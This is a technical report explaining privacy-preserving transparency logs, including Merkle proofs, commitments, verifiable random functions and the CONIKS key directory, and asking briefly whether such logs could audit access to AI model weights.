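# Privacy-preserving transparency logs: from CONIKS to deployed key transparency, and whether they could cover access to AI model weights

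## What a transparency log proves, and why a public one exposes too much

A transparency log is a record that one organisation, the operator, keeps in a form that lets outsiders detect any later change or removal. Outsiders need not trust the operator or hold a copy of the record. They keep a short fingerprint of it, and the operator has to back up its later answers with proofs that match the fingerprint. Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates began to use public logs of this kind in the 2010s. Privacy-preserving logs came later and allow much the same checks while keeping the entries unreadable to the people checking. WhatsApp, Messenger and Apple run them for the keys that protect private messages.

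### The false-key attack

In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the devices of the people in a conversation should be able to read it. Each device keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only his private key can decrypt it. To write to Bob, Alice therefore needs his public key, which she normally gets from a directory that the messaging company runs.

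The company could give Alice a false key by making its own key pair, filing the public half under Bob's name and sending that half to her phone. Her phone would then encrypt the message with the false key. The company would decrypt the message on its servers, read it, encrypt it again with Bob's real key and deliver it. Neither phone would show anything unusual. Such an attack is "extremely easy" for an operator because most services already route every message through their own servers, according to McMillion (2026) in *Key Transparency Architecture*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

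This can happen even if the company is honest. Melara, Blankstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *CONIKS* that intruders can break into a key server and that surveillance agencies can put legal or extralegal pressure on the company that runs it. Their design was the first to adapt transparency logs to users' messaging keys without publishing the directory. Alice and Bob could protect themselves by comparing their keys by hand, but *Why Making Johnny's Key Management Transparent is So Challenging*, a post by the CONIKS team on Freedom to Tinker, cites several studies in which most users found this cumbersome and made mistakes.

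With a transparency log, the company still runs the directory but must commit to its contents. Software can then check that Alice sees the same entry for Bob as everyone else does, including Bob, though it cannot easily check that the key in that entry belongs to a person called Bob. Bob's phone has a record of which keys are his, and any false key shown to Alice must also appear in the entry his phone checks.

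The log lets Bob's phone detect the false key only after the company has filed it, and the company may read some messages before then. Engineers at Google, Yahoo, Apple and Open Whisper Systems, whom the CONIKS team consulted in 2014 and 2015, raised this as a barrier to adoption.

### A log with eight entries

The proofs rely on hash functions, which take data of any length and return a string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Someone who holds the hash can therefore recognise the data later and detect a change to even a single character.

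A hash tree extends this from one piece of data to a long list. For example, a log might have eight entries, d0 to d7, each stating a user's name and public key. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives the rules for building the tree. The operator first hashes every entry to produce the leaf hashes h0 to h7. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, remains.

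```
                     R8
              /              \
            E                  F
          /   \              /   \
        A       B          C       D
       / \     / \        / \     / \
      h0  h1  h2  h3     h4  h5  h6  h7
      |   |   |   |      |   |   |   |
      d0  d1  d2  d3     d4  d5  d6  d7
```

Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for "followed by", the rules are:

- leaf hash: h2 = H(0x00 ‖ d2)
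- inner hash: B = H(0x01 ‖ h2 ‖ h3), and likewise up to R8 = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ F)

The prefix bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish the two kinds of hash, so nobody can pass off an inner hash as an entry. Because every hash depends on those below it, a change to d2 changes h2, then B, then E, then the root.

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time, so it cannot later deny having published that root. In most logs, the operator adds a batch of changes in each round, or epoch, and publishes a new signed root.

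Suppose Bob's entry is d2. The operator sends Alice the entry and an inclusion proof, a short list of hashes showing that the entry lies under the signed root. For d2 the list is h3, A, F. Alice's phone works upwards:

1. It hashes d2 to get h2.
2. It joins h2 with h3 and hashes them to get B.
3. It joins A with B to get E.
4. It joins E with F to get a root, and compares this with the root that the operator signed.

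If the two roots match, d2 is in the log. Alice has seen only three hashes and one of the eight entries. The number of hashes she needs grows by one each time the log doubles in size, so a log with a billion entries requires about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one, with every old entry still in its place. Suppose an outsider kept the root R6 from when the log held six entries. At that size the tree had E on the left and C on the right, so R6 = H(0x01 ‖ E ‖ C). The operator now publishes R8 and sends the outsider C, D and E. The outsider joins E and C and checks that the result is R6, then joins C and D to get F, joins E and F, and checks that the result is R8. Both calculations use the same E and C, which together fix the first six entries.

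Suppose the operator altered d2 between the two roots. The new tree has a different hash where E was. If the operator sends the old E, the second calculation fails, and if it sends the new hash, the first fails. To pass both, it would have to find two different inputs with the same hash. The same is true if it deleted d2.

The table lists the hashes that the operator sends in these and some other cases.

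| What the operator proves | What the checker already holds | Hashes in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| d2 is in the eight-entry log | d2, R8 | h3, A, F |
| d5 is in the eight-entry log | d5, R8 | h4, D, E |
| the eight-entry log extends the three-entry log | R3, R8 | h2, h3, A, F |
| the eight-entry log extends the four-entry log | R4, R8 | F |
| the eight-entry log extends the six-entry log | R6, R8 | C, D, E |

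The proof from four entries to eight needs a single hash because R4 is E. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), the IETF draft that specifies the messages and algorithms, shortens the other consistency proofs by having the checker keep a few inner hashes instead of the root. A checker that kept E and C from the six-entry log needs only D to check the eight-entry log.

Neither proof shows whether Bob has a second entry. Suppose d2 holds Bob's true key and the operator adds a false key for Bob as d6. The operator can send Alice d6 with a valid inclusion proof (h7, C, E), and when Bob's phone asks about d2, it also receives a valid proof. The log is consistent and no entry has been removed, but Alice is encrypting to the wrong key. In a log that stores entries in order of arrival, Bob can rule this out only if he, or someone on his behalf, reads all eight entries. Prefix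 trees remove that need by fixing each entry's position according to the name it concerns, and CONIKS uses them.

### Who can check what

The operator holds the full record, signs the roots and produces the proofs. It is also the party that could cheat, so the design does not rely on its assurances.

Each entry is filed under a label, such as a phone number or username, and the person it concerns is the label's owner. McMillion counts a user as the owner if the user starts every change to the label or must learn of every change. In owner monitoring, Bob's phone regularly checks his label for false entries. Nobody else can do this for him without knowing which keys are his. If his phone stays off for a year, a false key can remain in the log for that year even though every proof is valid.

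Bob may also have trouble convincing others that a key change was an attack. Melara and colleagues note that unless he signs each key change with his previous key, the log holds no cryptographic evidence that he did not request the new one. His contacts would see the same change if he had lost his phone and registered a new key.

An auditor is one of two kinds of outsider that check the operator without knowing anyone's keys. It goes through every batch of changes, confirms that the operator has built the tree correctly and only added to it, and signs the result. The operator sends users this signature with its answers. In a privacy-preserving log, the auditor sees masked labels and sealed values. It can tell that the operator removed nothing, but it cannot tell a false key from a true one. McMillion adds that this arrangement protects users only as long as the auditor does not collude with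 the operator.

A witness stores the last root it saw. When the operator publishes a new one, the witness requests a consistency proof and countersigns the new root if the proof holds. It doesn't need the log's entries, so it takes few resources to run. As a contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum (2022), an open-source logging project, explained, a witness's first signature is trivial because it has no earlier root to compare, and its later ones mean that the log, as that witness has seen it, has only grown. The operator might be showing someone else a different log, called a split view, so users need signatures from several independent witnesses to be confident that it is not.

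Published designs use these names differently. Melara and colleagues call a party that follows only the chain of signed roots an auditor, but this report would call it a witness.

### The public predecessor

Most of this machinery first came into wide use in Certificate Transparency. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority. Authorities sometimes issue certificates to the wrong party. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) reports that this happened several times a year. An attacker with a false certificate can place itself between a site and its visitors, much as the messaging company did with Alice and Bob. Under Certificate Transparency, the authority sends the certificate's data to a public log before issuing it. The log's operator returns a signed promise to include the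 entry within a set time, usually 24 hours, and a browser that enforces the scheme rejects a certificate without such a promise. Monitors, often large hosting companies acting for their customers, then download the log and look for certificates that the site's owner never requested. Laurie and colleagues require a monitor to inspect every new entry in every log it watches.

A monitor can solve the problem of the second entry by reading the whole log. In the example above, it would read all eight entries and find d6. But everyone else can read them too. Laurie and colleagues warn that malicious monitors can discover domain names that would otherwise be hard to find, and that a subdomain's name may reveal which software runs there, which helps an attacker choose a target. Some organisations avoid this by running a private certificate authority, whose certificates are exempt from logging. Eskandarian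 and colleagues consider this a bad trade-off, because an intruder who takes over the private authority may be able to eavesdrop on all of the organisation's traffic.

Checking a log also reduces users' privacy, because a browser that asks for an inclusion proof reveals to the log's operator which site its user has just visited.

### The same openness in a directory of people

Most domain names are meant for the public, but a list of the people who use a messaging service is not. If the company published its key directory the way certificate logs publish certificates, anyone could download every username or phone number on the service. The dates of the entries would show when each person joined. A new key under an old number would suggest that its owner had changed phones or reinstalled the app. A stalker or a hostile government could follow one person's entries for years without contacting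 them.

Companies currently control who can see this information. According to McMillion, a service can often reveal a person's membership only to their friends or contacts, and can block lookups between strangers. Operators also expect to keep private how many users they have, how quickly new ones join and how often existing ones change their keys. A fully public log would give competitors all of this information in signed form.

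Replacing the names with hashes does not help much. A computer can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers and look for matches in the log. Melara and colleagues explain that usernames can be guessed the same way. Hiding the names requires verifiable random functions and commitments.

It is also unclear who would monitor a public directory on the users' behalf. A company with a website may pay for monitoring or get it from its certificate authority. Individuals would need a monitor independent of the messaging company, and Melara and colleagues doubted that anyone would offer them this service for free. They counted hundreds of thousands of email providers and communication applications, most of them too small to attract independent monitors.

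### Two demands, and the records of access to model weights

A key directory therefore has to let outsiders check it, because the operator could cheat. It also has to keep its entries secret, because they describe people. Certificate Transparency makes its logs checkable by letting everyone read them, which would expose the entries in a key directory.

AI developers face the same problem with records of access to model weights. A model's weights are the numbers produced by its training, and someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The access records show who or what read, copied or moved the weights, when, where and with whose approval. A developer that keeps these records to itself can rewrite them after a theft or after breaking its own rules, so a regulator who relies on them has to trust the developer. Publishing them would give attackers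 the names of the staff with access, the machines that hold the weights and the hours people work.

Countersigned roots and consistency proofs could stop the developer from quietly rewriting such a record. It is less clear who would take Bob's role and recognise a false entry or notice a missing one. The question is whether a developer could open its weight-access records to outside witnesses without revealing its staff, infrastructure or working patterns, and how much assurance the witnesses' signatures would then provide.

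## Hiding entries with commitments and verifiable random functions

A key directory has to hide both the label, such as Bob's phone number, and the value filed under it, his public key, from people who have no reason to look him up. It also has to prevent the operator from changing either one later. A commitment meets both requirements for the value. The label needs a verifiable random function instead, because Alice has to be able to find Bob's entry from his number alone.

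### Commitments

A commitment is a short string computed from some data and a secret called the opening. It is hiding if someone who sees only the commitment cannot tell what the data is, even when they can list every value the data might take. It is binding if the person who made it cannot later find different data and an opening that together give the same commitment.

McMillion and Linker, in the November 2026 version of their draft, build commitments from HMAC, a standard way of hashing data together with a key:

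commitment = HMAC(Kc, opening ‖ label ‖ version ‖ value)

The version is a number that goes up each time Bob changes his key. Kc is a public 16-byte constant in the draft, so the hiding depends entirely on the opening. The operator generates a new opening of 16 random bytes for each commitment, which gives 2^128 possibilities. An attacker computing a billion billion hashes a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

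The opening is necessary even though nobody can guess a public key, because Bob's contacts already have his. If the log stored a plain hash of the key, any of them could hash their copy, find the match in the tree and know from then on which entry is Bob's.

The commitment is binding because the operator could open it in two ways only by finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 output. The draft's encoding prefixes the label and the value with their lengths, so the operator cannot shift the boundary between them and read the same bytes differently. Because the label and version are part of the input, the operator also cannot pass off the commitment from Bob's entry as Carol's.

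When Alice looks up Bob, the operator sends her Bob's key and the commitment's opening, which the auditor never receives. Her phone recomputes the commitment, then computes the prefix tree leaf, H(0x02 ‖ masked label ‖ commitment), and uses the inclusion proof to check the leaf against the signed root.

### Erasing a value by deleting its opening

A log is supposed to keep every entry, but privacy laws may require a company to delete a person's data. McMillion and Linker therefore recommend that operators be able to delete individual openings beyond recovery. After the operator deletes an opening and its copy of the value, the commitment stays in the tree and every hash above it still matches, but nobody can recover the value from the commitment or test a guess at it.

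This depends on how the operator produces its openings. The draft allows it to derive them from a secret key instead of storing random ones, as long as they look random to everyone else. If one key produces every opening, deleting a single opening achieves nothing, because the operator can recompute it. Using a separate key for each user or storing random openings would solve this.

Deletion also has limits that no choice of algorithm removes. If Alice's phone kept the opening, she can still prove what Bob's entry said. The masked label stays in the tree, so even after the value is gone, the operator can find Bob's entry and tell that he had an account. Once an operator deletes an opening, it can no longer prove what it filed. An operator that had filed a false key could use deletion to destroy the evidence, unless Bob or Alice had saved a copy.

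### Guessing names from their hashes

Bob's number has to lead to exactly one position in the tree, so a random opening would not work for the label. If the operator could mask the number with any random string, it could file Bob in two places under two different strings. The operator could get a single position from a plain hash by using the bits of H(label).

But anyone with a copy of the tree could then find the names by guessing. The table shows how long that takes for all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and for the work addresses of 3,000 employees whose names are known. The speeds are assumed round figures for current hardware.

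| Masking and attacker's hardware | Guesses per second | Ten billion phone numbers | 3,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, one processor core | 10 million | 17 minutes | 0.3 milliseconds |
| SHA-256, one high-end graphics card | 10 billion | 1 second | under a microsecond |
| Deliberately slow hash, one core | 10 | 32 years | 5 minutes |
| Deliberately slow hash, 10,000 rented cores | 100,000 | 28 hours | 0.03 seconds |

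With a slow hash, of the kind websites use to store passwords, searching the phone numbers takes a lot of computation. It gives the employees almost no protection, because an attacker needs only 3,000 guesses. Even an attacker who knows the names but not how the company forms its addresses could try a hundred formats for each person in about eight hours on one core. Mixing a public random string into the hash stops attackers from preparing tables in advance, but they can still run the search once they see the string.

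### Verifiable random functions

The operator needs a function that only it can compute but whose results others can check. Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced verifiable random functions (VRFs) with these properties in 1999. The version that most engineers now work from is RFC 9381, published in 2023 by Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*. They describe a VRF as the public-key version of a keyed hash. It consists of these algorithms:

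- Key generation produces a secret key SK, which the operator keeps, and a public key PK, which it publishes.
- VRF_prove(SK, label) produces a proof π.
- VRF_proof_to_hash(π) turns the proof into the output β, a short string that serves as the masked label.
- VRF_verify(PK, label, π) returns either "valid" together with β, or "invalid".

Verifiability means that Alice, who knows Bob's number and the operator's public key, can check that β is the correct output for that number. Uniqueness means that nobody, not even the operator, who knows the secret key, can find valid proofs for two different outputs under the same public key and label. Pseudorandomness means that anyone who has neither the secret key nor the proof for Bob's number cannot distinguish β from a random string, even after seeing outputs and proofs for any other labels they choose.

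A VRF should also resist collisions, so that Bob's number and Carol's never lead to the same position.

### The elliptic-curve VRF, step by step

Goldberg and colleagues specify one VRF based on RSA and another based on elliptic curves. The IETF draft uses the elliptic-curve one.

An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding together that many copies of it, which computers do quickly even for numbers with more than 70 digits. Recovering the number from the original point and the result is called the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a practical way to solve it on an ordinary computer. Everyone uses the same starting point B, which generates a group of q points, where q is a very large prime. The operator picks a secret number x and publishes Y = x·B as its public key.

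To mask Bob's label, the operator does the following. (RFC 9381 calls the point in step 1 H, but here H remains the hash function.)

1. It hashes the label, together with the public key, to a point P on the curve.
2. It computes Γ = x·P.
3. It hashes Γ, with some fixed bytes added, to get the output β.

Anyone can compute P, but only someone who knows x can get from P to Γ. The remaining steps produce a proof that the operator used the right x:

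4. It derives a one-time secret number k from its secret key and P, and computes U = k·B and V = k·P.
5. It hashes Y, P, Γ, U and V together and keeps the first 16 bytes as a number c, the challenge.
6. It computes s = k + c·x, modulo q.
7. It sends Alice the proof π, which consists of Γ, c and s. This takes 80 or 81 bytes, depending on the curve.

Alice's phone computes P itself by hashing Bob's number. It then computes s·B − c·Y and s·P − c·Γ, hashes these two points with Y, P and Γ, and checks that the result equals c. If the operator was honest, s·B − c·Y = (k + c·x)·B − c·x·B = k·B = U, and similarly s·P − c·Γ = V, so the phone hashes the same inputs as the operator and gets the same c. Once the check passes, the phone derives β from Γ, which determines where Bob's entry must be in the tree.

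This is a proof of equal discrete logarithms. It shows that the same number multiplies B to give Y and P to give Γ, without revealing that number.

A much smaller group, the powers of 2 modulo 23, makes the arithmetic easy to follow by hand. In this group, multiplying a point by a number becomes raising an element to a power. The group has 11 elements, so exponents count modulo 11. Let B = 2 and x = 7, so that Y = 2^7 = 13 (modulo 23). Suppose Bob's label hashes to P = 3. Then Γ = 3^7 = 2. With k = 5, the operator gets U = 2^5 = 9 and V = 3^5 = 13. If the challenge is c = 3, then s = 5 + 3·7 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11. Alice computes 2^4 / 13^3 = 9 and 3^4 / 2^3 = 13, which match U and V.

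Suppose the operator tries to put Bob somewhere else by using the exponent 8 for his label, giving Γ = 3^8 = 6. With everything else unchanged, Alice's second calculation gives 3^4 / 6^3 = 9 instead of 13, so her phone rejects the proof.

The operator could try to choose U and V so that the false Γ passes. If it sets U = u·B and V = v·P, and computes Γ with a different number x′ instead of x, then s has to equal both u + c·x and v + c·x′. Only one challenge allows this, c = (u − v) / (x′ − x). But the challenge is a hash of U, V and Γ, so the operator learns it only after fixing all three. Each attempt would succeed with a chance of one in 11 in the small example, and about one in 2^128 with a 16-byte challenge.

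### One label, one position

Uniqueness rules out the second entry for Bob that the eight-entry log allowed. If an operator could produce two valid outputs for his number, it could file his true key at one position and a false key at the other, as with d2 and d6. Because the output is unique, a phone looking for Bob's entry accepts only one position. A prefix tree holds at most one leaf at each position, so Bob and Alice see the same entry.

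The same property lets the operator prove to Alice that a label has no entry by showing that the label's position is empty, since the entry could not be anywhere else.

A keyed hash such as HMAC with a secret key would hide the names just as well and take much less computation. But Alice couldn't check the result, so the operator could give her a false position for Bob's number. If the operator gave her the key so that she could check, she could also hash all ten billion phone numbers and list the whole directory. A VRF lets Alice check the positions she asks about without being able to compute any others.

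In a log, the party that might cheat also generates the VRF key, so the properties have to hold for badly made keys too. The elliptic-curve VRF of Goldberg and colleagues keeps its uniqueness whatever key the operator chooses, provided that the checker takes the curve and the point B from a trusted source. Their RSA version guarantees uniqueness only if the key was generated correctly, and they forbid its use where an adversary may have made the key. For the elliptic-curve version, collision resistance also requires the checker to reject a few bad public keys, such as the one for x = 0, which gives the same β for every label.

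McMillion and Linker apply the VRF to the label and version together, so each new key Bob registers goes to a new position that appears unrelated to his earlier ones. An auditor can count the new entries in each epoch but cannot tell from their positions which belong to the same person. Bob can again have several entries, one for each version, so the protocol has to make sure that Alice gets the latest. CONIKS had used a VRF for the same purpose, to give each user a "private index".

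### What the proofs give away

An operator can safely show outsiders the output β, but not the proof π. Goldberg and colleagues warn that anyone with the public key and a proof can test guesses against it by running the verification on one phone number after another until it returns "valid". Sending Alice the proof for Bob's number reveals nothing new to her, since she knew the number before she asked. But an auditor who received the proofs along with the masked labels could recover the whole directory. An operator should therefore send a proof only to someone who has already named the label.

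The VRF's running time can also leak a little about the label. Both sets of algorithms in the current IETF draft turn the label into a point on an elliptic curve by trial and error. They hash the label with a counter, increasing the counter until the result is a valid point, which takes two attempts on average. Goldberg and colleagues advise against this method when the input is secret and the VRF runs while someone waits, because the running time depends on the label. They estimate that it leaks about one bit for most labels. They also specify variants that can run in the same time for every label, and there is no obvious reason for a directory meant to hide phone numbers not to use them.

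A VRF only stops guessing that doesn't involve the operator. Anyone may still be able to ask the operator about one phone number after another. At ten lookups a second, trying every ten-digit number would take 32 years, and the operator would probably notice long before that. At the same speed, an attacker could check 3,000 employees in five minutes. Protecting a small group therefore depends on the operator refusing lookups from strangers, an access rule separate from the VRF.

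### A stolen VRF key

An intruder who steals the secret key x can compute the masked label for any phone number. With a copy of the tree, the intruder can run the guessing attack again, though more slowly, because each guess now requires a multiplication on the curve. At an assumed 20,000 guesses a second per core, trying ten billion numbers takes about six days on one core, or a little over two hours on 64 cores. Trying the 3,000 addresses takes less than a fifth of a second on one core.

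Theft of the VRF private key exposes old entries as well as new ones, since the same key masked them all. In the IETF draft, the VRF public key is part of the log's long-term configuration, which the operator signs together with every root. An auditor that has followed the log for five years may hold five years of masked labels, and the stolen key would make them all searchable.

An intruder who obtains the VRF's secret key x can learn who is in the directory and when their entries appeared. The key doesn't automatically reveal the values, because the commitments depend on separate openings. It also doesn't let the intruder file a false entry unnoticed, because the VRF's uniqueness holds even against someone who knows x.

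An intruder may not have to break into the server to learn x. If the operator ever used the same k for two labels, anyone with the two proofs could calculate x = (s₁ − s₂) / (c₁ − c₂). Goldberg and colleagues avoid this by deriving k from the secret key and the label's point, so that different labels get different values of k.

The operator can replace a stolen VRF key, but the new key changes every label's output and so moves every entry in the tree. To an auditor, the new positions look random and unrelated to the old ones. An operator could therefore use the move to drop or replace an entry, and publishing the old key to prove that it had not done so would expose everyone's labels.

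*Rotatable Zero Knowledge Sets* (Chen, Dodis and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a rotatable VRF, which lets the operator change the key and prove that the new outputs belong to the same labels as the old ones, without revealing the labels. It uses the same algebra as the proof above. The operator picks a fresh random number r and makes r·x its new secret key. The new public key is then r·Y, and every old Γ becomes r·Γ. The operator must also prove that the same r connects all the old and new points, but it does not need a separate proof for each entry. It adds up the old points, each multiplied by a coefficient obtained by hashing the complete lists, does the same with the new points, and gives one proof of equal discrete logarithms for the two sums. If even one new point were not r times its old point, the new sum would almost certainly not be r times the old sum, and the proof would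 fail.

The auditor needs the points Γ for this check. A log that stores only β, the hash of Γ, would have to disclose the points when it changes its key. Disclosing them is safe as long as the log withholds c and s. The work grows with the size of the directory. For a billion entries, the operator needs about 14 hours on one core at the speed assumed above, and the auditor must read about 64 gigabytes of old and new points.

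Changing the VRF key protects only entries added afterward. An intruder with the old key and an old copy of the tree can still search that copy. If they also obtain the list that pairs old and new points, they can follow each identified entry to its new position. The operator cannot make those entries secret again, so a log that names people must be designed on the assumption that its VRF key may leak.

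### Quantum computers and hidden labels

A large enough quantum computer could calculate x from the public key Y, and so attack any log of this kind the way the thief does. The RSA version in RFC 9381 would fail in the same way. No such computer exists yet, but someone could save the masked labels and the public key today and attack them once one does.

The other protections would be affected less. The proof that each label has only one output does not depend on x being hard to find, so uniqueness plausibly survives. The commitments depend only on a hash function and a 128-bit opening, and the best known quantum search would still need around 2^64 steps to find one opening. A future quantum computer would therefore mainly threaten to expose names in old logs, with much less risk to the integrity of new ones.

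Researchers proposed several replacements in 2025 and 2026. Most of the proposals covered here are preprints or drafts. In *Unbiasable Verifiable Random Functions from Generic Assumptions* (2025), Brandt builds VRFs that don't rely on any one mathematical problem, such as discrete logarithms. He describes them as the first of their kind that are plausibly secure against quantum computers without an idealised hash function or a trusted setup. In *Key Updatable Hash Based VRF* (2026), Ghosh, Dutta and Mukhopadhyay use only hash functions and pseudorandom generators, and allow the key to be updated. In *Lattice-based Ring Verifiable Random Functions* (2026), Xu, Esgin and Steinfeld study a variant that lets a group member prove that an output came from the group without revealing which member produced it. Their security argument assumes an underlying VRF with uniqueness and pseudorandomness.

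The proposal closest to what a directory needs comes from the Ethereum blockchain. *Post-Quantum RANDAO* (Aryaethn, 2026), a draft from May, uses a plain keyed hash, y = H(key, input), and adds the missing zero-knowledge proof that the key's owner computed the output honestly, without disclosing the key. The forum version, *RANDAO Breaks at L*, warns that if the output is derived from a post-quantum signature, its uniqueness does not follow from the signature scheme and has to come from the hash function.

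Blockchains drive most of this work because they use VRFs to randomly choose who produces the next block. Their engineers have not settled on a replacement either. Algorand, a blockchain network, planned support for post-quantum signatures in the third quarter of 2026 but still listed the VRF under ongoing research. The *Post Quantum Cryptography Roadmap for Polkadot and JAM* says the Polkadot network can safely keep its hash functions but has to replace or supplement its VRF.

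A blockchain also needs secrecy from its VRF for less time than a directory does. The output has to stay unpredictable until the draw, after which the secret matters little. A directory has to give the same output for the same label for years, and keep the label hidden for as long as someone might care that Bob was in the directory. A scheme whose key changes every round would suit the blockchain but would force the directory to move all its entries each time. Until a suitable replacement is ready, an operator that wants to protect names for decades can limit the damage by giving the masked labels to as few outsiders as possible.

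## CONIKS: a directory that can be checked but not listed

Melara and colleagues presented CONIKS at a security conference in August 2015. It stores masked labels and commitments in a prefix tree and links the tree's signed roots into a chain. Alice's phone can check the key it receives for Bob, and Bob's phone can check his own entry, without either check revealing who else uses the service. Each phone monitors only its owner's entry, which takes a few hundred bytes per epoch.

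CONIKS assumes that the operator may cheat but has a reputation to lose. It cannot stop an operator willing to attack its users openly, but it does expose the attack.

### A prefix tree with four users

In a prefix tree, the bits of an entry's index determine its position. The path to an entry starts at the root, goes left for each 0 and right for each 1, and ends at the first point that no other entry's path reaches. Suppose a directory has four users, with indexes of eight bits instead of the real 256.

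| User | Index | Position in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 00101101 | 00 |
| Carol | 01100010 | 01 |
| Bob | 11001011 | 110 |
| Dave | 11110100 | 111 |

```
                     root
                0 /        \ 1
               N0            N1
            0 /  \ 1      0 /  \ 1
            LA    LC      E     N11
                             0 /   \ 1
                             LB     LD
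```

LA, LB, LC and LD are leaves, one for each user. E is an empty node, which marks that nobody's index begins with 10. The root, N0, N1 and N11 are interior nodes, which exist wherever two or more indexes share a beginning. The operator hashes each kind differently:

- interior node: N11 = H(LB ‖ LD)
- empty node: E = H(k_empty ‖ nonce ‖ 10 ‖ 2)
- leaf: LB = H(k_leaf ‖ nonce ‖ 11001011 ‖ 3 ‖ commitment)

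The constants k_empty and k_leaf distinguish the two kinds of node, as the prefix bytes did in the eight-entry log. The numbers 2 and 3 are the nodes' depths. The commitment covers Bob's name and his keys, and the nonce is a random value used for the whole tree.

The nonce and the position guard against an operator that searches for two nodes with the same hash, for example by trying many random openings. With a 256-bit hash, such a search takes about 2^128 attempts. If the same bytes were valid anywhere in the tree, the operator could search for a match at billions of positions at once. Including the position in each leaf and empty node limits the search to a single position. If the operator also picks a new nonce for every epoch, work on one epoch's tree is useless against the next, but every hash in the tree then changes each time.

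### Proving that an entry is there, or that none is

To look up Bob, Alice's phone needs his key, the opening of the commitment, the proof of his index, the nonce and three hashes: LD, E and N0. It then works upwards:

1. It checks the proof that Bob's name leads to the index 11001011.
2. It recomputes the commitment from Bob's name, key and opening, and hashes the leaf to get LB.
3. The third bit of the index is 0, so LB goes on the left: N11 = H(LB ‖ LD).
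4. The second bit is 1, so N11 goes on the right: N1 = H(E ‖ N11).
5. The first bit is 1, so N1 goes on the right. The phone computes H(N0 ‖ N1) and compares the result with the root that the operator signed.

The bits of the index dictate the order at every step, so the operator cannot use the same proof to place Bob somewhere else.

A proof of absence follows the missing name's path to an empty node. Suppose Alice looks up Erin, who has never registered and whose index would be 10011010. The path goes right, then left, and reaches E. The operator sends the empty node's prefix and depth along with N11 and N0. Alice's phone hashes the empty node to get E, computes N1 and then the root, and compares that root with the signed one. If the two match, the tree holds nothing under the prefix 10, where Erin's index would fall, so she has no entry.

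The path can also end at another user's leaf. Frank's index would be 01011100, which leads to position 01, where Carol's leaf sits. The operator sends Carol's full index and her commitment without its opening, together with LA and N1. The phone rebuilds LC, N0 and the root. It also checks that Carol's index, 01100010, begins with 01 but differs from Frank's. If Frank had an entry, two indexes would begin with 01, and position 01 would have to be an interior node with two leaves below it. Alice learns that some user has the index 01100010, but not that the user is Carol.

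### The private index

The index is the masked label. Melara and colleagues call it a private index and compute it as

index = H(VUF(name))

A verifiable unpredictable function (VUF) is a simpler relative of the VRF whose output need not look random. The output might reveal the name, so the operator hashes the output before using it as an index.

A signature scheme can serve as a VUF if each message has exactly one valid signature. Many common schemes don't qualify because the signer chooses a random number that goes into the signature, which would again let the operator file Bob in several places. The December 2014 draft by Melara and colleagues suggested RSA or BLS signatures instead, as David Leon Gil pointed out on a mailing list for secure messaging developers.

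The leaf commits to the name so that it can't serve as the entry for two names. A VUF does not rule out collisions, so an operator that chooses its secret key maliciously might find two names with the same index. If the leaf did not commit to the name, it could then pass as the entry for both.

The conference paper also describes an elliptic-curve version that is a full VRF, much like the one in RFC 9381. But the challenge c in its proof is computed from the label, U and V, without the output Γ. The operator can therefore choose U and V, compute c, and then choose a Γ that passes the checks. In the small group used earlier, where the correct output for Bob is 2, the operator can take U = 2^5 = 9 and V = 3^1 = 3. If the challenge is again 3, then s is 4, and Γ = 3 passes both checks, because 2^4 / 13^3 = 9 and 3^4 / 3^3 = 3, so the operator could prove two positions for Bob.

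The later version of the paper, last revised in April 2017, uses a corrected VRF. Melara and colleagues had copied the earlier scheme from a paper by Franklin and Zhang, and they credit Sharon Goldberg and Leonid Reyzin with finding a security error in it. That error is very probably the missing Γ.

### The chain of signed roots

At the end of each epoch, the operator signs the new root together with some other data:

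signed root = Sign(t ‖ t_prev ‖ root ‖ H(previous signed root) ‖ P)

Here t is the epoch number and t_prev is the previous epoch's number. The prototype uses clock times as epoch numbers, so they increase but are not consecutive. P summarises the operator's current policies, such as the public key for private indexes, the algorithms in use and when to expect the next root.

Each signed root contains the hash of the previous one, so the latest root commits the operator to all the earlier ones. If the operator signs two different roots for the same epoch and shows one to Alice and the other to Bob, it has to maintain two separate chains from then on, because each later root can contain the hash of only one of them. It also has to keep Alice and Bob on different chains, because a phone that receives a root from the wrong chain detects the mismatch immediately. The two signed roots are also evidence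 against the operator that anyone can check.

### Registration, lookup, monitoring and auditing

To register Bob, his phone creates a key pair and sends his name and public key to the operator. The operator adds the key to the tree only at the next epoch, which may be an hour away. So that Bob can receive messages at once, the operator signs a temporary binding containing the latest signed root, Bob's index and his new key. By signing it, the operator promises to include the key in the next tree. At the next epoch, Bob's phone checks that the key is there.

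The promise depends on the phone checking at the right time. The CONIKS project's website lists as an open problem that temporary bindings do not stop an operator from giving different people different answers.

In a lookup, Alice's phone requests Bob's key and receives the current signed root and either an inclusion proof or a proof of absence. In monitoring, Bob's phone looks up his name in every epoch and compares the key in the tree with the one it has stored. If the key changes unexpectedly, Bob's phone warns him. Alice's phone accepts the new key without warning her, because it has no way to determine whether Bob wanted the change and relies on his phone to detect unwanted ones.

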